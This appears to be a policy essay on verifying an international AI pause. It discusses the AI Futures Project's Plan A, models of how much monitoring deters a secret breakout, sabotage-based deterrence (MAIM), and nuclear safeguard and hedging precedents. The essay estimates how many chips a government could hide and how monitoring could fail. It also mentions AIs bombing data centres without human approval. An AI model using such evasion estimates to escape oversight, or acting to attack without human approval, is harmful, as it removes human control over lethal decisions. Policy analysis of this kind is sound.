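Plan A lets chips accumulate but tries to ensure that they would not survive a breakdown of the deal. In an interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo says that without this safeguard, countries that went back to racing might have ten to a hundred times as much computing power as before. He wants them to return to roughly where they were before the deal, which means destroying the data centres built since. The plan places each country's new data centres within the other's reach and makes their chips depend on encrypted "continue" messages from the rival. If the United States defected, China could stop sending the messages and bomb the buildings.

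Disabling a defector's data centres could remove its extra chips, but not what its people had learned. Davidson argues that a defector would copy out its new weights and methods before losing the data centres, and so begin the next race with a head start. It might also secretly disable the shutdown mechanism or send troops to defend the sites. If Europe also reached the frontier, some of its data centres would presumably be within China's reach and others within America's. Neither country could then stop a European breakout alone, and China and Europe together could stage one that America could not stop.

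Davidson worries most that governments would not carry out the threat. If the United States defected and China destroyed the American data centres, China would expect to lose its own in return. Its share of the world's computing power would also fall. In Plan A, China has 20% of that power in 2040 and the United States has 35%. Each country also keeps some chips in storage, in proportion to what it had before the deal. If only those chips survived, China would have 8% and the United States 80%.

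Destroying data centres would not be enough either, because a defector with chip factories and billions of robots could quickly rebuild them. Plan A therefore leaves the factories and robots open to attack by the rival too, and carrying out the threat would destroy most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia persuaded the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and he expects far greater pressure against an order to attack. He suggests that highly reliable AIs could bomb the data centres without human approval once they detected a violation. Leaders could then not hesitate, but nobody could stop an attack that began with a false alarm.

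For these reasons he would start by capping chips. If readable reasoning proved essential to safety, governments could lift the cap and build more data centres, though that would take time. If they instead let chips accumulate and then found they could not reliably detect violations or destroy data centres, they would have to persuade their countries to scrap very valuable equipment.

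## Secret programmes, detection and the time left to respond

A limit on AI deters cheating only if the other parties could notice a violation and act on it before the cheater crossed the threshold:

time to detect + time to respond < time to cross

Paul Nitze, a US arms control negotiator, gave the Senate much the same test in 1988. He said verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the Soviet Union the benefit. Inspectors could miss small violations, as long as these did not add up to an advantage before the United States could respond.

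Gan applies the condition to an AI pause. In his example, two countries pause for 24 months and inspectors commit to finding any secret programme within a year. That standard is barely enough on the first day, when a follower would need 12 months to catch up. By month 12, the follower would need only 8.6 months, so inspectors who found a programme ten months after it began would meet their standard but be too late. A long pause therefore needs a detection standard that tightens every year.

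### How quickly inspectors must notice missing uranium

The IAEA's model safeguards agreement, from the early 1970s, commits inspectors to the "timely detection" of any diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material. The agency estimates how long a prepared state would need to turn each type of nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb, and uses that estimate to set a goal for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion.

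| Material | Time to make metal bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as pure compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

These goals are too long to meet the condition above. A state with highly enriched uranium could finish the bomb parts before the month was up. For the other two materials, the goal equals the longest conversion time, which leaves no time to respond. The goals also don't depend on how many centrifuges a state has. In May 2025 Iran would have needed less than a week to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, while the shortest goal is a month.

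Inspectors can do better than the goals. They put cameras and seals on sensitive material and visit some plants without warning, so a state can't count on having the full month. The agency aims for a 90% chance of detecting the loss of one bomb's worth of the most dangerous materials, and a government might well decide not to risk being caught.

The IAEA's goals cover only material that a state has declared. In the 1980s Iraq passed its inspections while secretly building machines to enrich uranium, and the agency learned the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in the countries that accept it. Inspectors can wipe surfaces for dust, and a few particles of uranium may reveal that a plant has enriched further than its operators admit. An AI training run leaves no such trace in a building once the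 operators have erased the files. Inspectors looking for a secret AI project would have to rely on evidence from chips, electricity, heat and people.

### Spreading the plants among nations

In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson led a committee on how to control them. Its consultants, led by David Lilienthal and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wrote what is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which rejected a ban that relied on inspectors alone. They argued that if governments ran their own enrichment plants and reactors, each would suspect the others and try to be the best placed to make bombs, becoming what analysts now call a threshold state.

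The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority, which would own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. Governments would keep only the safer activities, such as research with small reactors. Any government running an enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, so inspectors could easily recognise a violation without having to work out why the government was running the plant.

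The consultants also wanted the Authority to spread its plants among nations, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would have enough warning to act, alone or together. Everyone would know of the seizure at once, and the government would still have to make the material and build the weapons. Meanwhile, the other nations would have similar plants to use.

Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946, which added a rule that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. Moscow had little reason to accept a ban that left its rival as the only country that had built a bomb. It rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949.

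The AI Futures Project's Plan A also uses geography as a safeguard. In 1946 the consultants wanted all the major powers to have plants, so that a seizure would begin a roughly even race. Plan A would instead put each country's new data centres where its rival can destroy them, so that a government seizing them would gain little. Seizing a data centre would give rivals much less warning than seizing an enrichment plant, because its chips could begin a forbidden training run the same day.

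The compute cap that Scher and colleagues drafted is closer to the 1946 idea of a simple signal, because anyone with more than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility would violate it, whatever the chips were used for.

### Finding the chips and checking their work

According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), computing power is one of the most promising things to verify, partly because developers will need more of it as AI systems gain wider abilities. Governments could track the movement of chips, redesign them so that inspectors can monitor them, or both.

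Plan A relies first on tracking AI chips. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explains that most of them sit in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide. Inspectors would trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Auditors in the factories would make sure new chips went only to licensed sites, where the rival government could install monitoring equipment. That equipment does not exist yet, but Alexander thinks developers could have it ready in one to two years. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

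Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering customers' questions needs much less traffic between servers. Equipment that restricts this traffic could let a site serve customers but make large training runs impractical. At sites licensed for training, inspectors could keep a sealed record of the work and rerun random samples of it on machines they trust. If the declared program did not reproduce the recorded results, the operator would have been running something else. These methods reveal little about the model, which matters to companies and armies that would refuse to show their code to a rival.

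Governments could combine these devices with interviews, whistleblower programmes and spying, so that a cheater would have to defeat several independent methods. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, considers some agreements workable but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in fields such as weapons. A ceiling would avoid much of that difficulty, because inspectors would need access to large data centres and could ignore chips in drones or missiles.

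Informants become less useful as AI improves. Suppose a secret project employs 300 people and each has a 0.5% chance a year of alerting a foreign government. The chance that at least one does so within a year is 78%. If AIs do most of the work and the project needs only 30 people, the chance falls to 14%. Real employees would not act independently, and a government could choose the most loyal people, but a smaller staff would still be less likely to leak.

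Better training methods could eventually make chip tracking ineffective too. Alexander expects a rule that does not depend on trust to become impossible once researchers can train a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant asked what would happen if the American and Chinese governments both learned of an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence. Each could use it without the other knowing. The agreement would then survive only if both governments feared superintelligence enough not to build it, even while suspecting that the other was doing so.

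### Half a million hidden chips

The AI Futures Project estimates that if China began a competent effort a year before the deal, it could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Alexander uses a round figure near the top of that range, with inspectors missing 1.5% of the chips. He reports that a project with the missing chips would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

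The scenario's secret Chinese project has about 500,000 of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents. Only half of the world's total is used for AI research, so the project's chips equal one two-hundredth of the research compute. Under Gan's square-root rule, the project would work at about one fourteenth of the speed of open research (the square root of 200 is 14.1), so a year of open research would take it about 14 years.

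This arithmetic combines the AI Futures Project's chip counts with Gan's elasticity, so it only checks the order of magnitude. The result fits one reader's interpretation of the scenario, in which the secret project reaches TED-AI in about 2043, some 13 years after the full pause began. The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of hidden chips. Its last column uses the AI Futures Project's steeper rule instead.

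| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | Share of the world's chips | Years to do one year's open research, square-root rule | Years, at five times the speed per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 22 | 77 |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 14 | 41 |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 8 | 19 |
| 3 million | 1.5% | 6 | 12 |

If inspectors missed 1.5% of the chips, a secret project would have 3 million of them and, under the square-root rule, would need about six years instead of more than ten. The AI Futures Project's median estimate was about 1.5 million chips, before allowing for the chance that the United States would discover the project. With either number of chips, whether the project would need over a decade depends on how strongly compute affects research speed.

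The table compares the secret project with all the world's research chips working together. Without a deal, though, competing companies would have divided those chips and kept many of their results secret. If the leading company had a fifth of them, a secret project with 500,000 hidden chips would have a fortieth of that company's supply and would need about six years to do what the company would do in one.

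Leaked methods would help the project too. If published methods cut the compute needed for a given model by two-thirds every year, they would make up for a 200-fold shortage of chips in about five years. Even then, the project would have fewer chips for experiments, and some methods work only at large scale. This is one of the main reasons the AI Futures Project wants progress to come mostly from more chips and wants regulators to hold back new algorithms.

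The most important assumption is probably the secret project's starting point. One member of the AI Futures Project wrote that secret projects would be much more worrying if the deal began after the Automated Coder. In the scenario, it begins about a year before. In Gan's model, a project with fixed chips and one fourteenth of a leader's speed would need about 37 years to get from the Automated Coder to TED-AI, nine years if it started halfway there and three if it started three quarters of the way. In Plan A the permitted level rises through the early 2030s, so a secret project that stole up-to-date weights could skip most of the slow work. Guarding the weights would therefore matter as much as finding the chips.

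Chip smuggling suggests that 500,000 chips could realistically go missing. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in breach of American export controls by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of the 660,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. A manufacturer's records would not lead inspectors to these chips, because the records end with the buyer who passed the chips on.

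On the other hand, American officials tracked these chips without Chinese help or inspectors in China. Plan A would provide both, and would give Chinese officials a reason to account for every chip. The 660,000 chips would be about 0.3% of the world's total in 2029, well within the range that Plan A's designers allow for.

A secret data centre with 500,000 H100s would use about 700 megawatts, most of the output of a large nuclear reactor, since each chip and its share of the servers and cooling use roughly 1.4 kilowatts. Newer chips do more work per watt and might cut this severalfold. In the scenario, the Chinese government builds the project under a hydroelectric dam, where it could draw power without a new line across the countryside.

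The group's members had different intuitions about secret projects while writing the scenario, and they remain very uncertain. They expect lie detectors and better monitoring by 2040. Even without these, they think inspectors would very likely find a project of this size, though they are less sure. Lie-detector tests would also have to be good enough for both governments to trust, and neither would want to let a rival's experts question its officials about anything else.

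### How much monitoring deters a breakout

Inspectors don't have to catch every cheater if the risk of discovery is enough to put governments off. Gan works out how much monitoring this takes, using a game between two countries that can each keep to a pause or secretly advance. He gives survival a value of 1 and full control over the future a value of 4. A country's payoff is then:

payoff = chance of survival × (1 + 4 × share of control) − development cost

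| Outcome | Chance of catastrophe | Share of control | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 10% | Half | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| One advances and the other never responds: the cheater | 20% | All | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| One advances and the other never responds: the victim | 20% | None | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Both race | 40% | Half | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Without monitoring, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and each get a payoff of 1.0 instead of the 2.5 they would get if both held back. Monitoring changes the result because a cheater whose rival finds out in time to respond gets only 1.0, the same as in an open race.

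Let *m* be the average number of findings a month that the monitoring would produce against a secret programme, and *w* the window in which a finding still comes in time. Discoveries arrive at random, so the programme escapes with probability e^(−m × w). A country complies if the certain 2.5 is worth at least as much as this gamble between 3.2 and 1.0. Rearranged, that gives:

m ≥ temptation / w

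The temptation measures how attractive cheating is compared with cooperating. Here it is the natural logarithm of (3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0), or 0.383. With a 12-month window, monitoring must produce at least 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. Halving the window doubles the required rate.

Each country will also refuse monitoring that costs it more than it gains from cooperating, which is 1.5. In Gan's example, one finding a month would cost each country 27, so the most either would accept is 1.5 / 27, or 0.056 findings a month. Together, the two limits require a window of at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost each country more than it gains from cooperating.

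The last month in which cooperation is possible depends heavily on how much monitoring costs and how long a country needs to restart its own programme after a finding:

| Cost of monitoring | Immediate restart | One month to restart | Two months to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Main example | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double | Never | Never | Never |

At the main example's cost, each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months. The 31.8 months in the first row is close to the end of the 36-month pause Gan assumes, when too little time remains for a breakout to succeed. All of these dates fall well short of Plan A's five-year pause. But Gan assumes the number of chips doubles every six months. If it doubled once a year, the main example's limit would come more than twice as late under the formula, provided the pause lasted long enough.

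Gan says he invented the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, so the months are much less informative than the relationships between them. His monitoring cost looks high beside Kokotajlo's estimate of 0.1% to 1% of a data centre's price. At the start of the pause, monitoring uses up 0.86 of the 1.5 each country gains from cooperating. If it cost a thousandth of that, neither government would have to ration it, and the question would be whether any amount of monitoring could find hidden chips.

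Inspections may have a bigger drawback than their expense, however. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal cheating also reveal military weaknesses. A foreign monitor in a data centre might show a rival which sites to attack. Gan leaves out this risk.

The minimum monitoring needed to deter a rational government would fail to detect 68% of secret programmes in time. It still deters because a government that cheats gives up a certain payoff of 2.5 for a 68% chance of 3.2 and a 32% chance of 1.0. But a leader who misjudged the odds or valued control more highly might cheat anyway, and would succeed about two times in three. Reaching the IAEA's 90% chance of detection would take monitoring six times as intense, which is more than three times what either country would pay for in the example. Even if both countries spent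 their whole gain on monitoring, about half of the programmes attempted at the start of the pause would escape timely detection.

An agreement could also make cooperation more attractive. If both countries commit to the same safety research and let inspectors verify it, the risk during the pause falls. In Gan's example, cooperation then lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9, although the follower can catch up just as quickly as before.

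### Rivals of equal strength

The window in Gan's game is the time a follower needs to erase the leader's lead. Two countries at the same level have no lead to erase, so a secret advance by either one puts it ahead immediately. If being ahead were enough to win, no finite amount of monitoring would deter a secret advance.

Being slightly ahead may not be worth much, so Gan assumes that a breakout benefits the cheater only after it has made as much progress as a leader would in a given number of months at full speed, starting from the Automated Coder. If the required lead is six months, no agreement is possible under his main assumption about the cost of monitoring. If it is nine months, an agreement can last until month 5.7, and if it is 12 months, until month 12.4. If a breakout benefits the cheater only once it reaches TED-AI, which takes 18 months at that speed, an agreement can last until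 month 22.8.

A follower is harder to deter the closer it is to the leader. Deterring one that is six months behind and has as much computing power as the leader would take 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and no agreement could start unless monitoring became cheaper. If both sides expected the leader to end an open race with 55% of the control instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the limit would fall from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

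This is awkward for Plan A, which would deliberately bring several countries to the same level by the middle of the 2030s. A ceiling that preserved the American lead would be easier to police under Gan's formula, but China would have less reason to accept it. Once the other countries had caught up, the agreement would depend on how far superintelligence lay beyond the ceiling. If a government could reach superintelligence within six months of starting to cheat, inspectors would have very little time to detect the violation.

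### What the others could do about it

After an open breakout, the fastest response would be to switch off the defector's chips. Under Plan A, the rival would already hold the means to do this at declared sites and could act within hours if its leaders were willing. A sneak-out is harder to answer this way because the secret project would use chips that its government had removed before monitoring began, so they would contain no shut-off device that a rival could control.

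Sanctions work whether a developer uses old chips or new ones, but they work slowly. An Iranian opposition group revealed the Natanz enrichment plant in August 2002. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in September 2005, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, more than four years after the plant was revealed. Governments had time for this because Iran did not begin enriching on an industrial scale until 2007. But a developer three quarters of the way to TED-AI might need less than three months to finish, even under an embargo on new chips.

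Sabotage would be quicker than sanctions. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposes that states deter each other by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and going as far as bombing its data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would make the attempt. Hendrycks later complained, in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, that Plan A's threat to destroy a defector's chips was a version of MAIM, and the group agreed to credit the idea.

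MAIM needs no treaty because the threat comes from each state's existing spies, hackers and missiles. Under Plan A, the two governments would instead agree to make their data centres vulnerable and to let each other watch them.

Critics of MAIM object that rivals could not see enough to act. They would have to know that a dangerous project existed, where its chips were and how close it was to the threshold. Satellites can show a large data centre, but a forbidden training run looks much like ordinary work from outside. METR, which had far more access than a hostile intelligence service would, still took 11 weeks to assess Anthropic. Gan's formula gives about the same time for the last quarter of the way to TED-AI.

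A government with poor intelligence about a secret programme might attack too late, or too early for fear of being late. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that no longer existed. Sabotage might also cause little delay. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so an attack that interrupted a run might set them back only days. To delay a project by months, the attacker would have to damage the chips or the power supply, or corrupt the work without anyone noticing.

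Monitoring would answer part of this objection, which is why the MAIM proposal also covers verification. But officials would still have to interpret the findings. A gap in a chip inventory could be an accounting error or the start of a secret project, and waiting for certainty would use up the time left to respond. Kokotajlo compares the contact he wants with the cooperation between American and Soviet officials during the Second World War, when their staffs were in constant touch (80,000 Hours). Officials who spoke every day might clear up an anomaly in a week instead of months.

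If sabotage worked, it would deter cheating more strongly than a threat to restart the race. Suppose a cheater caught by its rival received 0.6, the victim's payoff in Gan's game, instead of the 1.0 it would receive in an open race. By Gan's formula, the window would then need to be only 5.6 months, and cooperation would last until a little past month 24.

In Gan's game, the victim responds by restarting its development. This would be very effective against a small secret project. A leader with 200 times the research compute would move 14 times as fast, so it could stay ahead even if it found the project late, as long as the project was not about to cross. But restarting would also end the pause before any remaining safety problems were solved.

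The threat is credible only if the victim would rather race than let the cheater win. That holds for the payoffs above, where the victim gets 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from waiting. When Gan uses the risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario instead, an immediate race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, and the leader would rather wait. No amount of monitoring could then deter a breakout until about six months of safety research had made racing less deadly. Cooperation would be possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe were only 28%, the threat would be credible from the first day. But the countries would gain so little from cooperating that the agreement would fail almost immediately if monitoring cost as much as in the main example.

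To make its threat to restart credible, a government would need to keep its training teams together, its plans current and its chips ready. Without them it might lose a month or two, which is enough to shorten the agreement greatly in Gan's table. But a government planning a breakout would make the same preparations, and inspectors would have trouble telling the two apart.

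## Why states stop just short of the bomb

Scholars of nuclear weapons use the term hedging for staying below a threshold while deliberately keeping the option to cross it. Under a ceiling on AI, a government would be hedging if it kept its training teams together and its chips ready but trained nothing forbidden. Most countries that learned to make bomb material never built a bomb. The benefits they gained by stopping there are an imperfect guide to how governments and companies might behave under such a ceiling.

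### Three kinds of hedger

In the 1960s many analysts expected dozens of countries to build nuclear weapons, but few did. In *Never Say Never Again*, Ariel Levite argues that this was mainly because the United States had created a political climate that encouraged governments to hold back. He also argues that some of these governments kept the option open, a strategy he calls nuclear hedging. He defines it as maintaining, or appearing to maintain, a workable option to build nuclear weapons with the country's own technology within several weeks to a few years. A state can therefore hedge partly by bluffing.

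Levite places hedging between pursuing a bomb and giving up a weapons programme. The political scientist Vipin Narang, in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2017), counts it as one of four ways to pursue a bomb, alongside building one at full speed, in secret, or while a great power tolerates it. A government that accepts Narang's classification has more reason to treat a hedger as a danger.

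In his 2022 book *Seeking the Bomb*, Narang divides hedgers into three types, which Douglas Shaw (2022) sets out in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, a review of the book:

- A technical hedger faces no acute threat. It develops the relevant technology, and its position on the bomb is "explicitly not now, but implicitly not never".
- An insurance hedger faces an acute threat but has a formal guarantee of protection from a great power. It shortens the time it would need to build a bomb and makes clear what would cause it to do so, usually the loss of the guarantee.
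- A hard hedger faces an acute threat and has no guarantee, but its politicians do not agree on building a bomb. It moves close to one and leaves the decision open.

If the politicians of an unprotected state agree on getting the bomb, Narang expects the state to stop hedging and start building. Iran looks like a hard hedger, since it let its breakout time fall to about a week without deciding to build.

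All three types stop short of the bomb on purpose, as another review of the book (NDU Press, 2024) emphasises. A country with ordinary civil technology may own the same plants and stop at the same point because it only wanted electricity. The Netherlands, for example, hosts a large Urenco enrichment plant and has shown no serious interest in nuclear weapons.

Civil motives for enrichment have recently become more plausible. Russia has more than 40% of the world's enrichment capacity, and after it invaded Ukraine, the United States passed a law banning imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028. According to RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, some countries are considering building their own enrichment plants to guard against fuel shortages. Reprocessing also has a civil purpose, because a reactor uses only about 5% of the energy potential of its uranium before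 operators have to replace the fuel. But the Carnegie Endowment notes that only a few countries have pursued reprocessing, so a country that does tends to attract more suspicion.

*The Nature of Nuclear Hedging*, a chapter in *Living on the Edge*, proposes distinguishing hedgers from countries with civil ambitions by considering together a country's technical development, its leaders' public statements about the nuclear programme, and its nuclear diplomacy. A state that enriches far more uranium than its reactors need might have a poorly planned energy policy. If its leaders also describe its enrichment plants as a source of national strength and its diplomats resist inspections, hedging becomes the more likely explanation.

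### Japan's plutonium

Japan owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium. It keeps between eight and nine tonnes at home and the rest in Britain and France, whose plants reprocessed Japanese fuel. At the IAEA's figure of 8 kg per bomb, the plutonium in Japan alone is enough for more than a thousand weapons. Plutonium from power reactors is harder to use than weapons-grade plutonium because it gives off more heat and stray neutrons, but a capable designer could still make a bomb from it. Japan also enriches uranium, and since 1993 it has been building a reprocessing plant at Rokkasho that could separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year. The plant's owner has postponed its completion more than 25 times.

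In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought Japan could build at least a crude bomb within a year. Other estimates run from under six months to two years, according to *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*. Unlike Iran, Japan would not need to enrich anything first, so most of that time would be spent designing and making the weapon.

There is good evidence that some Japanese officials valued this option. An internal Foreign Ministry paper from 1969 recommended that Japan do without nuclear weapons for the time being, keep the economic and technical potential to make them, and prevent other countries from interfering with it. Satoshi Morimoto, who became defence minister in 2012, described the civil nuclear programme as a latent deterrent.

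Narang classes Japan as an insurance hedger because its restraint depends on American protection. By his account, Japanese leaders of all parties hint at building a bomb whenever the country's security worsens, and the United States responds by repeating its promise to defend Japan. In January 1965, three months after China's first nuclear test, Prime Minister Eisaku Satō told President Johnson he thought Japan should have nuclear weapons if China did, and Johnson promised that America would defend Japan. After North Korea's first test in October 2006, Japan's foreign minister said there was nothing wrong with discussing nuclear weapons. The US Secretary of State was in Tokyo within ten days to reaffirm the guarantee.

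The plutonium itself is weaker evidence of hedging than it looks, because Japan could have built up much the same stock even if nobody in Tokyo had wanted the option of a bomb. Japan imports nearly all its fuel, and it planned to run a new generation of reactors on plutonium. The prototype, Monju, leaked sodium coolant in 1995 and hardly ran again before the government decided to scrap it in 2016, which left much of the plutonium without a use. Local politics also gave the government a reason to continue with reprocessing. The prefecture around Rokkasho accepted used fuel from the rest of the country on the understanding that the plant there would reprocess it, so cancelling the project could mean sending the fuel back to power stations that are short of storage space. Officials may have come to value the option of a bomb only after the energy programme gave it to them.

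American protection is less certain than it used to be. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026) explains why such guarantees are hard to believe. A war in Asia could threaten Japan's existence but not America's, so the United States could stay out to avoid nuclear retaliation. If Japan lost faith in the guarantee, its response under Narang's scheme would depend on whether its politicians agreed on building a bomb. If they did not, Japan would become a hard hedger, with the same plants as before and no protector. Shaw points out that nobody has shown whether such a consensus exists.

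Brazil enriches uranium too, but it has no nuclear-armed neighbour to fear, and its policy does not depend on an American guarantee. Its armed forces ran a secret enrichment programme in the 1980s, and its navy now wants enriched uranium for a nuclear-powered submarine, a use for which the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members withdraw material from normal inspections. If Brazil is hedging at all, it is a technical hedger. The United States can reassure Japan by repeating its guarantee, but no single promise would settle doubts about Brazil. A joint agency that Brazil and Argentina set up in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear plants did the most to ease those doubts.

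### How many states stopped

The most systematic count of enrichment and reprocessing plants comes from Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*. They began with the 69 countries that had built a research reactor, assuming that a country without one was very unlikely to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. They searched trade journals, IAEA records and other sources for plants, and counted a plant only if at least two independent sources confirmed it. They found 241 plants from 1939 to 2012.

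| Group | Countries |
|---|---|
| Built a research reactor | 69 |
| Built at least one enrichment or reprocessing plant | 31 |
| Built at least one such plant with a military purpose | 22 |
| Built nuclear weapons | 10 |

About two-thirds of the countries that could make bomb material did not go on to build a bomb. At least twelve of those that stopped had a plant with a military purpose, so restraint was not limited to countries that had only wanted electricity. Japan is not among the twelve, because Fuhrmann and Tkach did not count a plant as military merely because it kept open the option of building a bomb.

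A country with just one small laboratory counts as latent, so Algeria and Romania are on the same list as Japan. Laboratories make up 40% of the plants. A stricter definition would mostly remove countries that never built a bomb, which would raise the share that did. The count may also miss some secret plants, since 21 of the 31 countries built at least one plant in secret.

### Does the option protect anyone?

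*Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann, 2024) gives the fullest account of how the ability to build a bomb might protect a country that doesn't have one. The country can threaten to build a bomb if attacked, threaten to build one and then use it, or leave its rivals unsure whether it already has one. In March 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that an attack would force his country to build nuclear weapons. In early 1991 Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander in the Gulf War, feared that Iraq might have a crude nuclear device, although it did not.

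These threats have weaknesses. The punishment comes late, so an attacker may expect to win the war or destroy the plants first, or its leader may expect to be out of office by then. Building a bomb would also cost the country making the threat money and expose it to sanctions. And the threat may provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. In 18 cases between 1942 and 2000, governments seriously considered striking a rival's nuclear plants. Fuhrmann concludes that the strategy works best for a country that has a great deal at stake, is known to be able to make bomb material, and convinces others it is not already building a bomb.

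Fuhrmann and Tkach tested whether latency deters attack by studying pairs of countries from 1945 to 2000. For each pair and year, they recorded whether one country started a dispute involving the threat, display or use of force against the other. They took an existing statistical model of such disputes and added whether each country had latent capability, measured as an enrichment or reprocessing plant in operation. With everything else in the model held at its average, a country with latent capability was nearly 40% less likely to be the target of a dispute. The effect remained when they accounted separately for active weapons programmes, which did not themselves protect a country. Latent countries were also 77% more likely to start disputes, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once the model included weapons programmes.

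Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark reached nearly the opposite conclusion two years later in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*. They used a different research design and a wider set of military and bargaining outcomes, and concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They expected the capability Iran kept under the 2015 deal to do Iran more harm than good, and offered this as a reason to worry less about the deal.

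Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, argues that latency is most useful for winning concessions in a sweet spot between too little capability and too much. A state with too little cannot credibly threaten to build a bomb, while one with too much cannot credibly promise not to, which gives Washington less reason to offer concessions in return. In his 2023 book, which New Books Network's *Leveraging Latency* summarises, he places the sweet spot around the point where a state gains the ability to make fissile material. The book's four cases (Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran) show how the bargaining works but are too few to show how often it succeeds.

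A study of American diplomacy supports the same conclusion. In *Atomic Ambiguity*, Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (2022) found a significant correlation between the United States offering a country cooperation and that country openly having laboratory-scale plants. They suggest that uncertainty about a country's intentions can give Washington a reason to court it. Openness and small scale would also make a promise of restraint easier to believe.

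### Why the studies cannot settle it

Countries that acquire enrichment plants may already differ from others in how likely they are to be attacked. Even if latency had no effect on conflict, it would look like a deterrent if most of these countries were rich American allies, whose alliances protected them, and like a provocation if most had dangerous neighbours. Researchers can adjust for alliances, wealth and past disputes, but not easily for a government's private fear of being attacked, which may be why it built the plant.

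Fuhrmann accepts that the earlier studies, including his own with Tkach, may not show cause and effect. He also objects that they ask whether latency works in general, when it may work under some conditions and backfire under others. In *Reaping Rewards*, a later chapter of his book, Fuhrmann (2024) therefore estimates what followed when countries first became latent. The chapter covers deadly military disputes, international crises, how closely countries' foreign policies aligned, and where the United States stationed troops. Designs of this kind generally compare the change in a country that became latent with the change over the same years in similar countries that did not. This removes the effect of fixed differences between countries, such as geography, but not the effect of a threat that grew while a country was building its plant. A growing threat is a common reason to build one.

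Overall, he found that latency strengthened deterrence and brought influence, but also set off conflict and arms races. In a 2025 talk that the consultancy NSI summarised in *Influence Without Arms* (2025), he attributed the difference to restraint. Rivals tended to adopt friendlier policies towards latent states that held back, while states actively seeking weapons faced entrenched opposition and sometimes risked attacks on their plants.

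In August 2026 Fuhrmann, in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, named Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as especially well placed to benefit from latent deterrence. The effect is also hardest to isolate in these countries, since all three have American protection and few people expect anyone to attack them soon. Some sceptics of latent deterrence still accept a modest version of it. Christopher Ford, a former American official who argued in 2010 that actual weapons must count for more than potential ones, wrote in *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents* (2024) that states close to having a weapon do appear to gain at least some deterrence.

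There is evidence that latent nuclear capability protects countries that others trust not to build a bomb, but little evidence of how much. There is even less evidence about countries under suspicion, which are the most likely to want that protection.

### When everyone is at the threshold

All of this evidence comes from a world in which some states had nuclear weapons, whereas under a ceiling on AI nobody would be above the threshold. The closest nuclear parallel is the American writer Jonathan Schell's 1984 proposal that the nuclear powers dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them. Schell argued that each would refrain from attacking because its victim could rearm. The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz objected that in a crisis states would hurry to rearm before a rival could exploit a temporary advantage. Their disagreement remains untested because no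 such world has existed.

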